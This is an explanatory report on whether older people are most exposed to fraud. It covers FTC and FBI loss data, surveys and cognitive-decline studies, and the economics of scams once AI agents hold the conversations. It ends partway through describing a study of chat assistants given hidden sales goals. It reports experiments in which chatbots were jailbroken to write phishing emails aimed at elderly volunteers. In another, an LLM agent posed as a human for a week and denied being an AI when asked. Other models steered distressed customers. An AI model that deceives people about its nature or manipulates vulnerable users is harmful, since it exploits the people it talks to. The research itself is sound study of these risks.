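Surveys disagree about how age affects a person's chance of losing money to fraud. American complaint data for 2025 partly support the usual headline that older people are hit hardest. Older people who reported a fraud were less likely than younger ones to have lost money, but those who had usually lost more. Whether older people are the most exposed depends on whether one measures the chance of a loss or its size. It also depends on which older people one means, since a healthy 65-year-old and a 90-year-old with dementia fall into the same age band.

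### Fewer losses, but larger ones

Each year the FTC reports to Congress on fraud against people aged 60 and over. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the latest edition, *Protecting Older Consumers 2025–2026*, published on 19 October 2026. People in this age group filed 469,597 fraud reports in 2025, and about 123,000 of them (26%) mentioned a loss. The losses came to just over $3 billion, five times the 2020 total.

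Younger people who report fraud are more likely to have lost money, but older people's losses are typically larger. In the FTC's 2024 data book, more than 40% of people in their twenties who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with about a quarter of people in their seventies. The median loss was a little over $400 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for people in their seventies. In 2025, the median was about $900 for everyone aged 60 and over and $2,000 for people aged 80 and over, the highest of any age group (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*).

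Those percentages exaggerate the difference between the age groups, because older people also report many frauds they saw through. The FTC therefore also compares the groups per head of population. On that measure, people aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report a loss in 2025. The previous year's edition, the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses when a fraudster reaches them, or more inclined to report frauds that cost them nothing. That inclination could explain why they file more reports without a loss, but not why they report fewer losses. They may also encounter fewer frauds, or be less willing to admit to a loss.

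Losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports and 70% of the dollars lost. The FTC received 6,769 such reports, up from 1,136 in 2020, with an average loss of roughly $310,000. The other 116,000 or so people lost a little under $8,000 on average, and half of all the older people who reported a loss had lost about $900 or less. Adjusted for population, older people were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report a loss above $100,000, so they do rank first among victims if only these largest losses are counted.

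Older people's exposure also depends on the type of fraud. In 2025 they were more than four times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech-support scam, in which the fraudster pretends to fix the victim's computer. They were about twice as likely to report a loss to a fake prize or lottery and 48% more likely to report one to a romance scam, but less likely to report one to a fake online shop. In 2024 they were also much less likely to report a loss to an investment scam, although older people lost more money to investment scams than to any other type in both years.

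In 2024, people over 80 filed most of their loss reports about phone calls, while older people as a whole filed most of theirs about social media. Someone else, such as a relative or carer, filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with 4% for people in their sixties, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Relatives are more likely to report a loss of $20,000 than one of $200, which probably explains part of the high median loss for the oldest group.

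### Losses per head and per dollar of wealth

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) breaks down by age the complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last two columns below show the FBI's figures divided by rounded population estimates for each age group, a calculation the FBI does not make.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint | Complaints per 100,000 people | Losses per person |
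|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $0.6 billion | $5,000 | 250 | $13 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 | 330 | $37 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 | 400 | $70 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 | 300 | $90 |
| 60+ | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,300 | 250 | $94 |

People aged 60 and over had the most complaints and the largest losses in total, and AARP's *New FBI Report*, a summary by the American organisation for people over 50, says in its headline that older adults were "Hit Hardest". But this group has no upper age limit and includes about 82 million people, roughly twice as many as any of the ten-year age bands. Per person, people in their forties complained the most, and people over 60 complained about as often as people in their twenties.

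Losses per head rise steeply up to the fifties and then barely change, and the gap between $90 and $94 is too small to mean much. Employers may have borne some of the losses in the middle age bands, because the FBI's total includes $3 billion from business email compromise, where a fraudster tricks a company's staff into paying a false invoice or changing bank details. Without such cases, people over 60 would probably stand out more. About a fifth of complaints and losses have no recorded age, and nobody knows how those would split by age.

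Age groups can rank very differently by reports than by money lost, even for a single crime such as sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. People in their twenties sent the FBI 22,061 reports of sextortion in 2025, and people over 60 sent 6,121. But the older group lost $14.9 million, about twice as much as people in their twenties. People under 20 reported 11,316 cases and only $1.3 million in losses. Those losses greatly understate teenagers' exposure, because most of the harm from sextortion is fear and shame.

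Older people also have more to lose. Americans aged about 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the country's wealth, and those over 80 hold another 11%, for a total of 62% (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). In the FBI's data, people aged 60 and over account for 46% of the losses for which the age is known. Younger people therefore report nearly twice as much loss per dollar of wealth as older people do.

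That comparison has its own problems. Much of older people's wealth is in houses and pensions, which are harder to send to a stranger than a bank balance. The share of wealth lost is also a poor guide to whether a victim can recover. A 30-year-old who loses everything has decades of earnings ahead, while a retired person may have to live on what remains. The FTC describes impostor scams that drained older people's life savings. Severity is probably the best argument for treating older people as especially exposed, but neither agency tracks which victims recover.

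### How much goes unreported

The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025. The upper figure is about 40 times what they reported, and the range is so wide because of a single assumption. News reports differ slightly on the lower figure. Novak gives $13.5 billion, while Rijo and Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) both give $13.3 billion, which is more likely to be right.

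The FTC explained its method alongside its 2024 estimate, which ranged from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. It took its reporting rates from a study that compared the customer records of companies in nine FTC fraud cases with the complaints in the FTC's database. Only 2.0% of the people affected had complained where the average loss was below $1,000, compared with 6.7% where it was higher.

For the high estimate, the FTC divides reported losses by those rates. If people reported $67 million of losses above $1,000, for instance, it assumes that the true figure was $1 billion. For the low estimate, it does the same for losses below $10,000 but assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. Applied to older people, the calculation looks roughly like this:

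| Size of loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.2 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $76 billion |
| Total | $5.3 billion | $10.1 billion | $81 billion |

(The reported total is more than the $2.4 billion in the FTC's headline for that year because it includes some complaints from the FBI and allocates losses with no age attached. The high total differs slightly from the published one because of rounding.)

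The total depends almost entirely on the last row, where the evidence is weakest. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study has no direct evidence of how often people report losses that large. The assumption that everyone reports them is certainly wrong, because many people are too ashamed to tell anyone. But 6.7% may be far too low, because someone who lost $300,000 has a much stronger reason to contact the authorities than someone who lost $1,500. The true total could be almost anywhere between the totals these two rates give.

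The choice of assumption also affects how older people's losses compare with everyone else's. Older people bore 32% of all fraud losses in 2024 on the low estimate and 42% on the high one. Because people aged 60 and over make up about 30% of American adults, their losses per head would be about 10% higher than younger adults' on the low estimate and more than 60% higher on the high one.

Both estimates also assume that people of different ages are equally likely to report a loss of a given size. The FTC's method overstates older people's share of unreported losses if they report more readily than younger people, and understates it if dementia or fear of losing their independence keeps them from reporting. The FTC makes a similar assumption about reports that give no age, which made up more than half of reports in 2025.

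### What surveys of older people find

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people who never complained to anyone. *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older Adults in the United States* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) pooled 12 studies with 41,711 participants and estimated that 5.4% of older people, or about one in 18, experience fraud in a year (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 7.6%). The estimate covers fraud by strangers but not exploitation by relatives and carers.

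The estimated prevalence of fraud depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. Studies that described specific kinds of fraud found 7.1%, while studies that asked one general question found 3.6%. People may forget a small loss until something reminds them of it, or may not think of a worthless "miracle" supplement as a fraud.

A rate of 5.4% would mean about 4.4 million victims a year among the 82 million Americans aged 60 and over. Adjusting for reports with no age given raises the FTC's 123,000 loss reports to roughly 270,000, or about 6% of the estimated number of victims. This is only a rough check because the surveys are older and used different definitions, but the result is close to the reporting rates that the FTC found using a completely different method.

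Burnes and colleagues had no younger comparison group, so their 5.4% can't show whether older people fall victim more often than anyone else. Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed the evidence on that question in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence That Older Adults Are Disproportionately Victimized by Consumer Fraud*. They found no good evidence that underreporting by older people hides a higher rate. The FTC's per-head figures for 2025 are consistent with their conclusion, at least for the number of victims.

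Surveys are much worse at measuring how severe losses are. In an FTC survey of mass-market fraud in 2017, the median victim lost $100, and three-quarters of victims lost $250 or less. If one older person in 3,000 loses more than $100,000 in a year, a survey of 3,000 older people would find about one such case, and might well find none, even though these losses account for most of the money lost.

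Surveys also tend to miss the people one might worry about most. Burnes and colleagues say their result applies to cognitively intact people who live in the community. People with moderate dementia often can't take part in an interview about last year's finances, and people who don't realise that their new "investment adviser" is a fraudster will report no fraud.

### Are older people hit harder by AI-related fraud?

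The FTC's report to Congress contains no figures on scams that use AI, as Novak notes. The FBI first published such figures in its 2025 report. The bureau tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. AARP puts older adults' share of the AI-related losses at $352 million, or 39%.

People over 60 account for about 37% of all losses reported to the FBI, as CyberScoop notes. Their 39% share of AI-related losses is only slightly higher, which suggests that AI-related fraud is much like other online fraud in this respect. Both shares are high for a group that makes up less than a quarter of the population. The two-point difference amounts to about $22 million, which is what around 70 victims would lose at $310,000 each, the average for six-figure losses in the FTC's data.

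Even the direction of the difference is uncertain. The 37% is a share of all losses, including the fifth for which the age is unknown. Among losses where the age is known, the older group's share is 46%. If people who complained about AI gave their age more often than other complainants, older people could have a smaller share of AI-related losses than of losses in general.

AI-related losses also involve a different mix of frauds. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of these losses came from investment scams. That is 71%, compared with 41% of all losses reported to the FBI. Researchers would therefore have to compare age groups within each type of fraud before attributing any difference to AI.

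Another problem is that the tag covers only complaints that mentioned AI. It leaves out victims who never realised they were dealing with AI, and the FBI warns that the true numbers could be higher. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading system.

So the FBI's figures provide no good evidence that AI has shifted fraud towards or away from older people. They also don't distinguish fraud by autonomous agents from fraud by criminals who used a chatbot to correct their spelling.

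### Age and cognitive decline

Older people could be more exposed because they are more likely to have wealth, free time or a landline, none of which makes a person easier to deceive. The argument that they are more susceptible usually rests on cognitive decline, which varies greatly between people of the same age. *Estimating the Prevalence of Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment in the US* (Manly, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that about 10% of Americans aged 65 and over had dementia and another 22% had mild cognitive impairment. Dementia affected about 3% of people in their late sixties and 35% of those aged 90 and over. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to a person's cognition at 67, though a much better one at 92.

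Some of the best evidence on cognitive decline and fraud comes from the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which tests older people in and around Chicago every year. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave 935 participants without dementia a short questionnaire on scam awareness. They asked, for example, whether participants answered the phone when they didn't know who was calling, and whether they had trouble ending a call from a telemarketer. Over about six years, 151 participants developed Alzheimer's dementia. Each point lower on the seven-point awareness scale was associated with a 56% higher rate of developing it.

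The result held when the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores on ordinary cognitive tests. Among participants who later died and had an autopsy, lower awareness also went with more Alzheimer's-related changes in the brain. Judgement about strangers may therefore begin to decline before memory tests detect a problem. If so, some people become easier to deceive while they, their families and their doctors believe nothing is wrong.

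However, the study measured awareness and did not record whether anyone lost money. A low score is also not a diagnosis. Only 16% of participants developed Alzheimer's dementia during the study, so even at double the risk, most people with low scores would not have developed it in that time. Boyle and colleagues judged the questionnaire too weak to predict an individual's outcome.

The same research group then tested behaviour. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented a government agency and contacted 644 people by post, email and phone with a warning about their Social Security and Medicare accounts. The participants were 86 years old on average. The researchers sorted them by how they responded:

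- 441 people (68%) did not engage.
- 97 people (15%) engaged but voiced doubts.
- 106 people (16%) engaged without voicing doubts.

Just over half of the 203 people who engaged showed no scepticism. That is a high rate for a story from a stranger, but the people in the sample were very old, and a real fraudster would still have had to get them to pay.

The people who engaged but voiced doubts had better cognition and financial literacy than the 441 who did not engage, and a smaller proportion of them had dementia. The people who engaged without doubts had the lowest scam awareness. Some people with dementia may not have engaged because they never opened the letter, could not manage to call back, or had someone else answer their phone. Cognitive decline can apparently reduce a person's contact with fraudsters while making each contact more dangerous. A scam agent that kept calling at different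 times of day might remove some of this accidental protection, but nobody has tested this.

Plenty of people who engaged without doubts had no dementia, so cognitive impairment can't be the whole explanation. The psychologists Nathan Spreng and Natalie Ebner, who study deception in old age, look for other explanations. *Financial Exploitation Is Associated With Structural and Functional Brain Differences in Healthy Older Adults* (Spreng, Cassidy and colleagues, 2017) compares brain scans of 13 older people who had been financially exploited with scans of 13 similar people who had encountered an attempt and avoided it. The exploited group had a thinner cortex in the anterior insula, which helps to signal that something is risky, and in a part of the temporal lobe involved in understanding other people's intentions.

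That fits the idea that some older people lose a gut sense of danger while their reasoning stays intact. But the study had only 26 participants, so the finding is at best a reason for further research. The scans were also taken after the exploitation, so they may partly reflect the months of stress and depression that a ruinous fraud can cause.

### Phishing experiments

None of the studies of decline had a younger comparison group. *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (Lin, Capecci and colleagues, 2019), an experiment by Ebner's group, included 100 younger and 58 older internet users. Phishing emails try to get the reader to click on a malicious link, and the researchers sent each participant simulated ones for 21 days. The participants didn't know that the emails were part of the study, and software on their computers recorded their clicks.

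About 43% of the participants clicked at least once, and older women were the most susceptible group. Younger users clicked less as the three weeks went on, but older users did not. Older users also rated their own susceptibility lower than younger users did. With AI agents, the difference in learning may matter more than the difference in clicks, because an agent can keep sending new variations for as long as its operator likes.

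In *Who Falls for Phish?*, Sheng, Holbrook and colleagues (2010) found the opposite age pattern. They asked 1,001 people to play an office worker going through an inbox, and those aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to fall for the phishing emails. Role-play is less realistic than the other study's three weeks of emails in people's own inboxes. Both studies could be right if susceptibility is high among the young, falls in middle age and rises again late in life. We can't tell from these samples, because the other study had only 58 older people and this online one probably included few people in their eighties.

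The experiment that comes closest to testing a scam agent is Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, conducted alongside a Reuters investigation. The researchers sent 108 older volunteers in the United States phishing emails written by commercial chatbots. About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked on a link. Five of the nine emails tested drew at least one click.

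With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Differences between the nine emails are even less reliable, because each is based on a handful of clicks. Agreeing to take part in research may also have made the volunteers more alert than usual, or more willing to click.

The experiment showed that chatbots available to anyone in 2025 could write emails that some older people would click on. It had no younger group to compare with the 11% of older volunteers who clicked, so it doesn't show that older people are more susceptible to AI-written emails. Younger people might have clicked just as often, or more often. The experiment also didn't include emails written by human fraudsters, so it can't show whether AI made the attempts more effective.

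After clicking, a victim must usually still enter a password or pay before losing anything, and a bank may stop the payment. In the formula for expected loss, the 11% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these volunteers who would have complied with a single campaign of this kind, and it does not measure how much they would have lost. The emails were also one-off messages. An agent that answers questions, adapts its story and returns the next day would test different weaknesses, such as the trouble ending a conversation that Boyle and colleagues asked about. Researchers could test the cognition of people aged 20 to 90, send them all the same AI-written messages, and let the conversation continue after the first reply. This would separate the effect of age from the effect of cognitive decline, which none of these phishing experiments did.

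## Whom do scammers pursue when AI agents do the work?

Who loses money to fraud depends partly on whom fraudsters pursue. Fraudsters who need people to hold the conversations must drop most prospects early. If AI agents can hold those conversations at much lower cost, more people become worth pursuing, mainly those who look too sceptical or too poor to justify a human's time. Some evidence suggests that fraudsters now contact a wider range of people, but there is no good evidence yet that the mix of victims has changed.

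### Why a scam email can be absurd

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why fraudsters name a country that many people associate with scams, when someone who has invented a secret fortune could just as easily claim to be in Switzerland. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and another 34% named a different West African country.

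Herley argues that the absurd story works as a filter. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes labour. Someone who writes back for three weeks and then gets suspicious has wasted three weeks of the fraudster's time. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone who would back out later, so those who reply are mostly very credulous. Herley argues that a more believable email would bring in more replies and more people willing to pay, but less profit. The fraudsters need not have reasoned this out, since those who tried more believable stories may have earned less and given up.

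Herley worked from economics and did not interview any fraudsters. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, mostly trafficked workers, between 2022 and 2025. The compounds specialised in romance-baiting, where the fraudster builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

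The stories in these scams are believable. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men would ask few questions about it. Workers filtered people in conversation instead. They had to find out each person's age, job, family background and investment experience within the first few chats, and the team then decided whether to continue. The team dropped people who had little money, replied rarely, kept voicing doubts or didn't form a bond. So Herley seems to be right that costly labour makes fraudsters selective, though they don't need an absurd story to select their targets.

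### When a person is worth pursuing

Herley calls a person viable if they would pay when pursued. The fraudster can't observe this directly but can observe clues, such as where someone lives and works, which Herley combines into a single score, x. The expected return from pursuing a person with that score is:

**P(viable | x) × G − P(non-viable | x) × C**

Here P(viable | x) is the chance that someone with score x would pay, and P(non-viable | x) is the chance that they wouldn't. G is the fraudster's net gain from a person who pays, and C is the cost of pursuing someone, which the fraudster loses if that person doesn't pay.

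Pursuit is profitable when this return is above zero. If P is the chance of paying, that means P × G > (1 − P) × C. Adding P × C to both sides gives P × (G + C) > C. Since G is what remains after costs, G + C is the whole sum the victim hands over, and the rule becomes:

**chance of paying × gain before costs > cost of pursuing**

The table applies the rule to three invented costs.

| Cost of pursuing one person | Chance of paying must exceed (if the gain is $1,000) | Gain must exceed (if the chance is 1%) |
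|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | $10,000 |
| $10 | 1% | $1,000 |
| $1 | 0.1% | $100 |

Suppose that 1% of a million people would each pay $1,000 if a fraudster pursued them. Given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the fraudster's clues identify the one who would 90% of the time. Herley works out this case for a cost of $100 per person pursued. The figures for $1 come from applying his method to the lower cost.

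| | $100 per person | $1 per person |
|---|---|---|
| People pursued | 16,000 | 647,000 |
| People who pay | 3,400 | 9,900 |
| Share of those pursued who pay | 21% | 1.5% |
| Profit | $1.8 million | $9.2 million |

When it costs $100 to pursue each person, the fraudster's best strategy is to ignore more than 98% of the population, including two-thirds of the people who would have paid. Pursuing everyone would cost $100 million and bring in $10 million. At $1 each, pursuing everyone would cost $1 million, so it would be almost as profitable as choosing targets carefully. Nearly two-thirds of the victims at the lower cost are people the fraudster would have ignored at $100 each.

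### Who comes within reach

Sceptical people are the clearest example of targets who become worth pursuing when AI agents do the work. If replies are expensive, a scammer wants sceptics to delete the first email so that no money is wasted on answering them. An AI agent can answer their doubts for as long as they keep writing, at almost no cost, so the scammer gains by sending a believable story that draws them in. People who rely on scams being obvious then lose that protection.

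People with little money also become profitable targets. Someone with $300 to lose and a 2% chance of paying brings a scammer $6 on average, which wouldn't cover $100 of human labour but would cover an AI agent that costs $1.

Scammers who use AI to target speakers of smaller languages save money on recruitment. A gang that wants to defraud Georgians needs workers who write good Georgian, and it must spread the cost of hiring them over relatively few potential victims. A language model that writes or translates Georgian removes most of that cost.

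None of this makes anyone else safer, because trusting people with large savings are still the best prospects, whatever a scam costs to run. If the number of fraudsters stayed the same, the new victims would be in addition to the old ones.

The number of fraudsters may well grow, too. In Herley's example, an attacker has $10,000, pays $20 per attempt, and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Even if each success is worth far more than $20,000, the attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding one victim. At $1 per attempt, that chance falls to less than one in 10,000. Cheap agents would let people with small budgets run scams that used to require capital.

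AI agents could also help fraudsters choose their victims better. Herley argues that when victims are rare, attackers can make money only if they can tell who will pay, but they can learn to tell only from many past victims. An operator whose agents have held a million conversations has a record of who paid and what each person said early on. Better selection would counteract the effect of lower costs, because a fraudster with accurate clues wastes less effort on people who won't pay.

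### Limits other than labour

All this assumes that talking to victims is the main expense, which may not be true. Herley points out that criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage money mules, people who pass stolen money on. He also stresses that a rich person isn't necessarily a viable target, because the attempt fails if the fraudster can't get the money out irreversibly.

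Suppose a fraudster spends $1 on an agent for each target and $300 on laundering for each victim who pays. If the chance of success is 1%, the gain from each victim must exceed $400, compared with $100 without laundering costs. A person with $200 is never worth defrauding, however gullible they are. For someone with $1,000, the chance that they pay must exceed only 0.14%, compared with 0.1% without laundering costs. Because the fraudster pays for laundering only after a scam succeeds, this cost protects poor people much better than it protects sceptical people.

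They may also be lower than when Herley wrote. Romance-baiting victims often buy cryptocurrency and send it themselves, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in four years. An industry that can move this much has enough laundering capacity, at least for large payments.

Bank checks reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. If banks stopped 70% of payments, the minimum chance of paying that makes a target worth pursuing in the $1 example would rise from 0.1% to about 0.33%. Banks would have to stop 99% of payments to return it to the 10% that applied at $100. Stopping that many seems unrealistic, but a check that stops most payments still prevents most of the losses.

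People's limited attention is harder to put into the formula. Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger once a month might answer it, but someone who gets 20 a day probably won't answer any. Each victim also has only one set of savings to lose. Herley notes that attackers who compete for the same victims reduce one another's returns. As agents multiply, the total number of victims should rise much less than the number of attempts. But this would not protect any particular group, except perhaps people who stop answering strangers.

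Defenders can also automate conversation. Herley suggested flooding fraudsters with fake targets, since a small drop in the share of real victims can cause a large drop in profit. Lacsina reports in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* that AI bots posing as victims have held 2.5 million conversations with scammers, which works out to an average of about three and a half minutes each.

Decoys work best against fraudsters who rely on human labour. In the example with a million people, a fraudster who pays $1 per conversation and pursues everyone would still break even with nine convincing decoys for every real person. At $100 per conversation, pursuing everyone loses money even without decoys, and each decoy the fraudster selects wastes a hundred times as much. If fraudsters automate the conversations, it will take far more decoys to do the same damage.

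### Can an agent do the talking?

An experiment by Gressel and colleagues provides the best evidence that an agent can replace the human in a long scam. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scam tactics. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which the volunteers believed was a person.

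The agent had a backstory, a daily agenda and summaries of earlier chats. It split its replies into several messages, made small typing errors and waited a few minutes before answering. If the volunteer went silent, another model call predicted whether they would welcome a friendly check-in.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment platform. Ten volunteers (46%) complied with the agent's request, and four (18%) complied with the human partner's. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more, and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

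With so few people, the true rates could plausibly be about 27% to 65% for the agent and 7% to 39% for the humans. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, so some of the gap may come from which app people were willing to install. The human partners were staff doing this as part of their job, and they had neither the months of practice that a compound worker has nor the threat of a beating. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably have done better.

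The volunteers came mostly from a university, and ten of the 32 who started dropped out. They were told to talk to both partners, so the study couldn't measure how many people would ignore a stranger's first message. Installing a free app is also very different from sending someone $10,000. So the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money, and the experiment provides little evidence about who is most susceptible. It does show that an agent built on models that are now well out of date could keep up a false identity for a week and use the resulting trust to obtain a small favour.

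One volunteer suspected that the replies came from an AI, asked, and believed the denial. In separate tests, the researchers gave three commercial models the same instructions and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times. None of the answers disclosed that they came from an AI.

Short attacks, such as phishing emails, can be tested on more people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails tailored to each of 101 recipients. Unlike the experiment on older volunteers, this one included emails written by human experts. Emails from the human experts and from the fully automated system each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 56% for AI with human help and 12% for the control emails. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person.

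Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested phishing emails on some 7,700 employees of a German university and found that humans were clearly better than a model at personalising them. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. The rate was 10.0% for emails that a model had personalised from a web search of the recipient's address, and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand.

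The automated emails may have done so much worse here because the employees had received a warning and training materials a week before, the models were freely available ones running on the researchers' own computers, and a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the rival emails. The 24.2% is also based on only 100 emails. Because the experiment was large, the 10.0% is the more reliable figure for a cheap, fully automated campaign against people who have been warned, but a fraudster with better models could probably beat it.

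Cost affects whom scammers choose more than email quality does. The researcher spent seven minutes on each handwritten email, while an automated one cost about $0.03. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the handwritten emails cost about $9.60 per click and the automated ones about $0.30. Writing to all 3,310 people in the automated group by hand would have taken nearly ten working weeks. Herley's rule implies that a fraudster could accept a much lower success rate at the automated price.

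In the same experiment, employees with the most information about them online clicked on the personalised emails only about half as often as those with less. Czybik and colleagues suggest that more prominent people may be more aware of phishing, and they found that the models reused less of the available detail when there was a lot of it. A human attacker with time for 20 emails would probably research the prominent people, but software can write to everyone with a staff page, including those who seem easier to fool.

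### What scam compounds use AI for

Real operations are less automated than these experiments. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards. All of them said that workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish or translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described trials of more automated methods, such as letting one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. None reported an agent that built trust on its own from beginning to end.

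Insiders said the main reason was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. This complicates the $100 and $1 example, since a compound that pays its workers next to nothing saves little by replacing them. Automation therefore changes the choice of victims more for fraudsters who pay wages or work alone. However, model prices have been falling, and police raids make compounds riskier to run.

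Scammers still rely on people to take the money. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made contact and built trust, while the other 13% handled extraction, management, laundering and technology. Insiders said managers trusted only their most skilled closers with extraction, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. If cost followed headcount, automating everything except that 13% would cut a $100 cost to $13. Boston Consulting Group forecasts a similar fall of 90% in the cost of running a scam within two years, as reported in KATC's *AI powered scams cost Americans billions*. With either reduction, a target would be worth pursuing if they had around a 1% chance of paying, which is a much lower threshold than before but still far above 0.1%.

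*Deceptive by Design* (2026), by the non-profit C4ADS, is the most detailed account of the software. It analyses tools used in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program connects to 15 messaging and social media services, generates automated replies and suggests follow-ups. Its developers also planned a shared register, similar to the lists of past victims that fraudsters trade, where users could check whether a colleague had already talked to a target. Another program translates chats in more than 100 languages and has a chatbot that helps workers pose as, for example, engineers. These features make human scammers more productive, and C4ADS found no scam that ran without a human.

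ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, shows how many people one scammer can reach with such software. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and chatted with more than 100 people at a time. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. They included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a dairy farmer in Georgia and a security guard in Poland.

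The economic argument predicts targets like these, since few are likely to be rich and several speak languages that few scam workers know. The records are the best evidence so far that cheaper conversation widens the range of targets. But 50,000 people in a month is more than 1,600 a day, so most can have received little more than an opening message. The records also come from only one worker, and it is unclear how many of the 50,000 paid or whether the same compound would have ignored them before.

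Other operations use AI to target a narrower group. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Reuters account, describes Okindo, a Kenyan man forced to work in a compound that used ChatGPT to target American estate agents. He found agents through their advertisements on property websites and approached dozens a week, posing as a wealthy investor. Reuters couldn't verify all the details, though they matched the accounts of about a dozen other forced workers. Estate agents suit this scam because they earn commissions by answering strangers who claim to have money. Fraudsters evidently still find it worthwhile to select their victims when the potential gain from each is high.

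### Has the mix of victims changed?

Older people account for a growing share of reported losses, which one would not expect if fraudsters had mainly added poorer victims. AARP notes that losses reported to the FBI by people aged 60 and over rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 26% for all ages. Those figures imply a rise of about 12% for everyone else, including people who gave no age.

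AI may not have caused this shift, and the FBI has no AI-related figures from earlier years for comparison. But the shift would make sense if AI had made it easy to contact people while skilled closers, the scammers who persuade targets to pay, remained scarce. An operation that can start 50,000 conversations but finish only a few hundred would send its closers the people with the most money, many of whom are old. A wider range of people would then receive scam messages, while the losses would become more concentrated.

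Dollar totals are a poor test of whether poorer or more sceptical people have become victims. If AI had led to 100,000 additional victims in 2025, each of whom lost $300 and complained to the FBI, they would have added $30 million to a total of $20.9 billion, or about 0.14%. Researchers would have to count victims by income, language and type of fraud, before and after fraudsters automated their conversations.

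## Which customers do AI advisers with hidden goals exploit?

Many customers describe their circumstances when they ask a business for help. If the business has given its chat assistant a hidden goal, the assistant can use those circumstances to steer them. In a large test, most language models with such a goal did this more to customers who mentioned distress or money trouble than to customers who said the opposite. Trials with human participants show that advisers with hidden goals also change what people choose. But these trials did not test whether distressed or poor customers are easier to sway, so there is much better evidence about which customers assistants target than about which ones they succeed in influencing.

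Nobody knows how many businesses use AI assistants with hidden goals. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found chatbots from outside suppliers on more than 10,000 websites, with many of the chatbots used for customer service. It also cites a crawl of about 11,000 shopping sites that found manipulative design on 11% of them. Neither figure measures the use of assistants with hidden goals, though the second suggests that some businesses would be willing to use them.

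### Separating the goal from the model's own advice

An assistant that recommends the expensive option may be giving the same advice it would give without any instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore established what each model recommended by default before they gave it a goal. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They asked the model 20 times which of two options a customer should take. They kept the scenario only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of the clear answers agreed.
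2. They made the *other* option the goal, by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions that a business writes and its customers never see.
3. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence. In one message the customer disclosed a vulnerability, and in the matched control the customer said the opposite.
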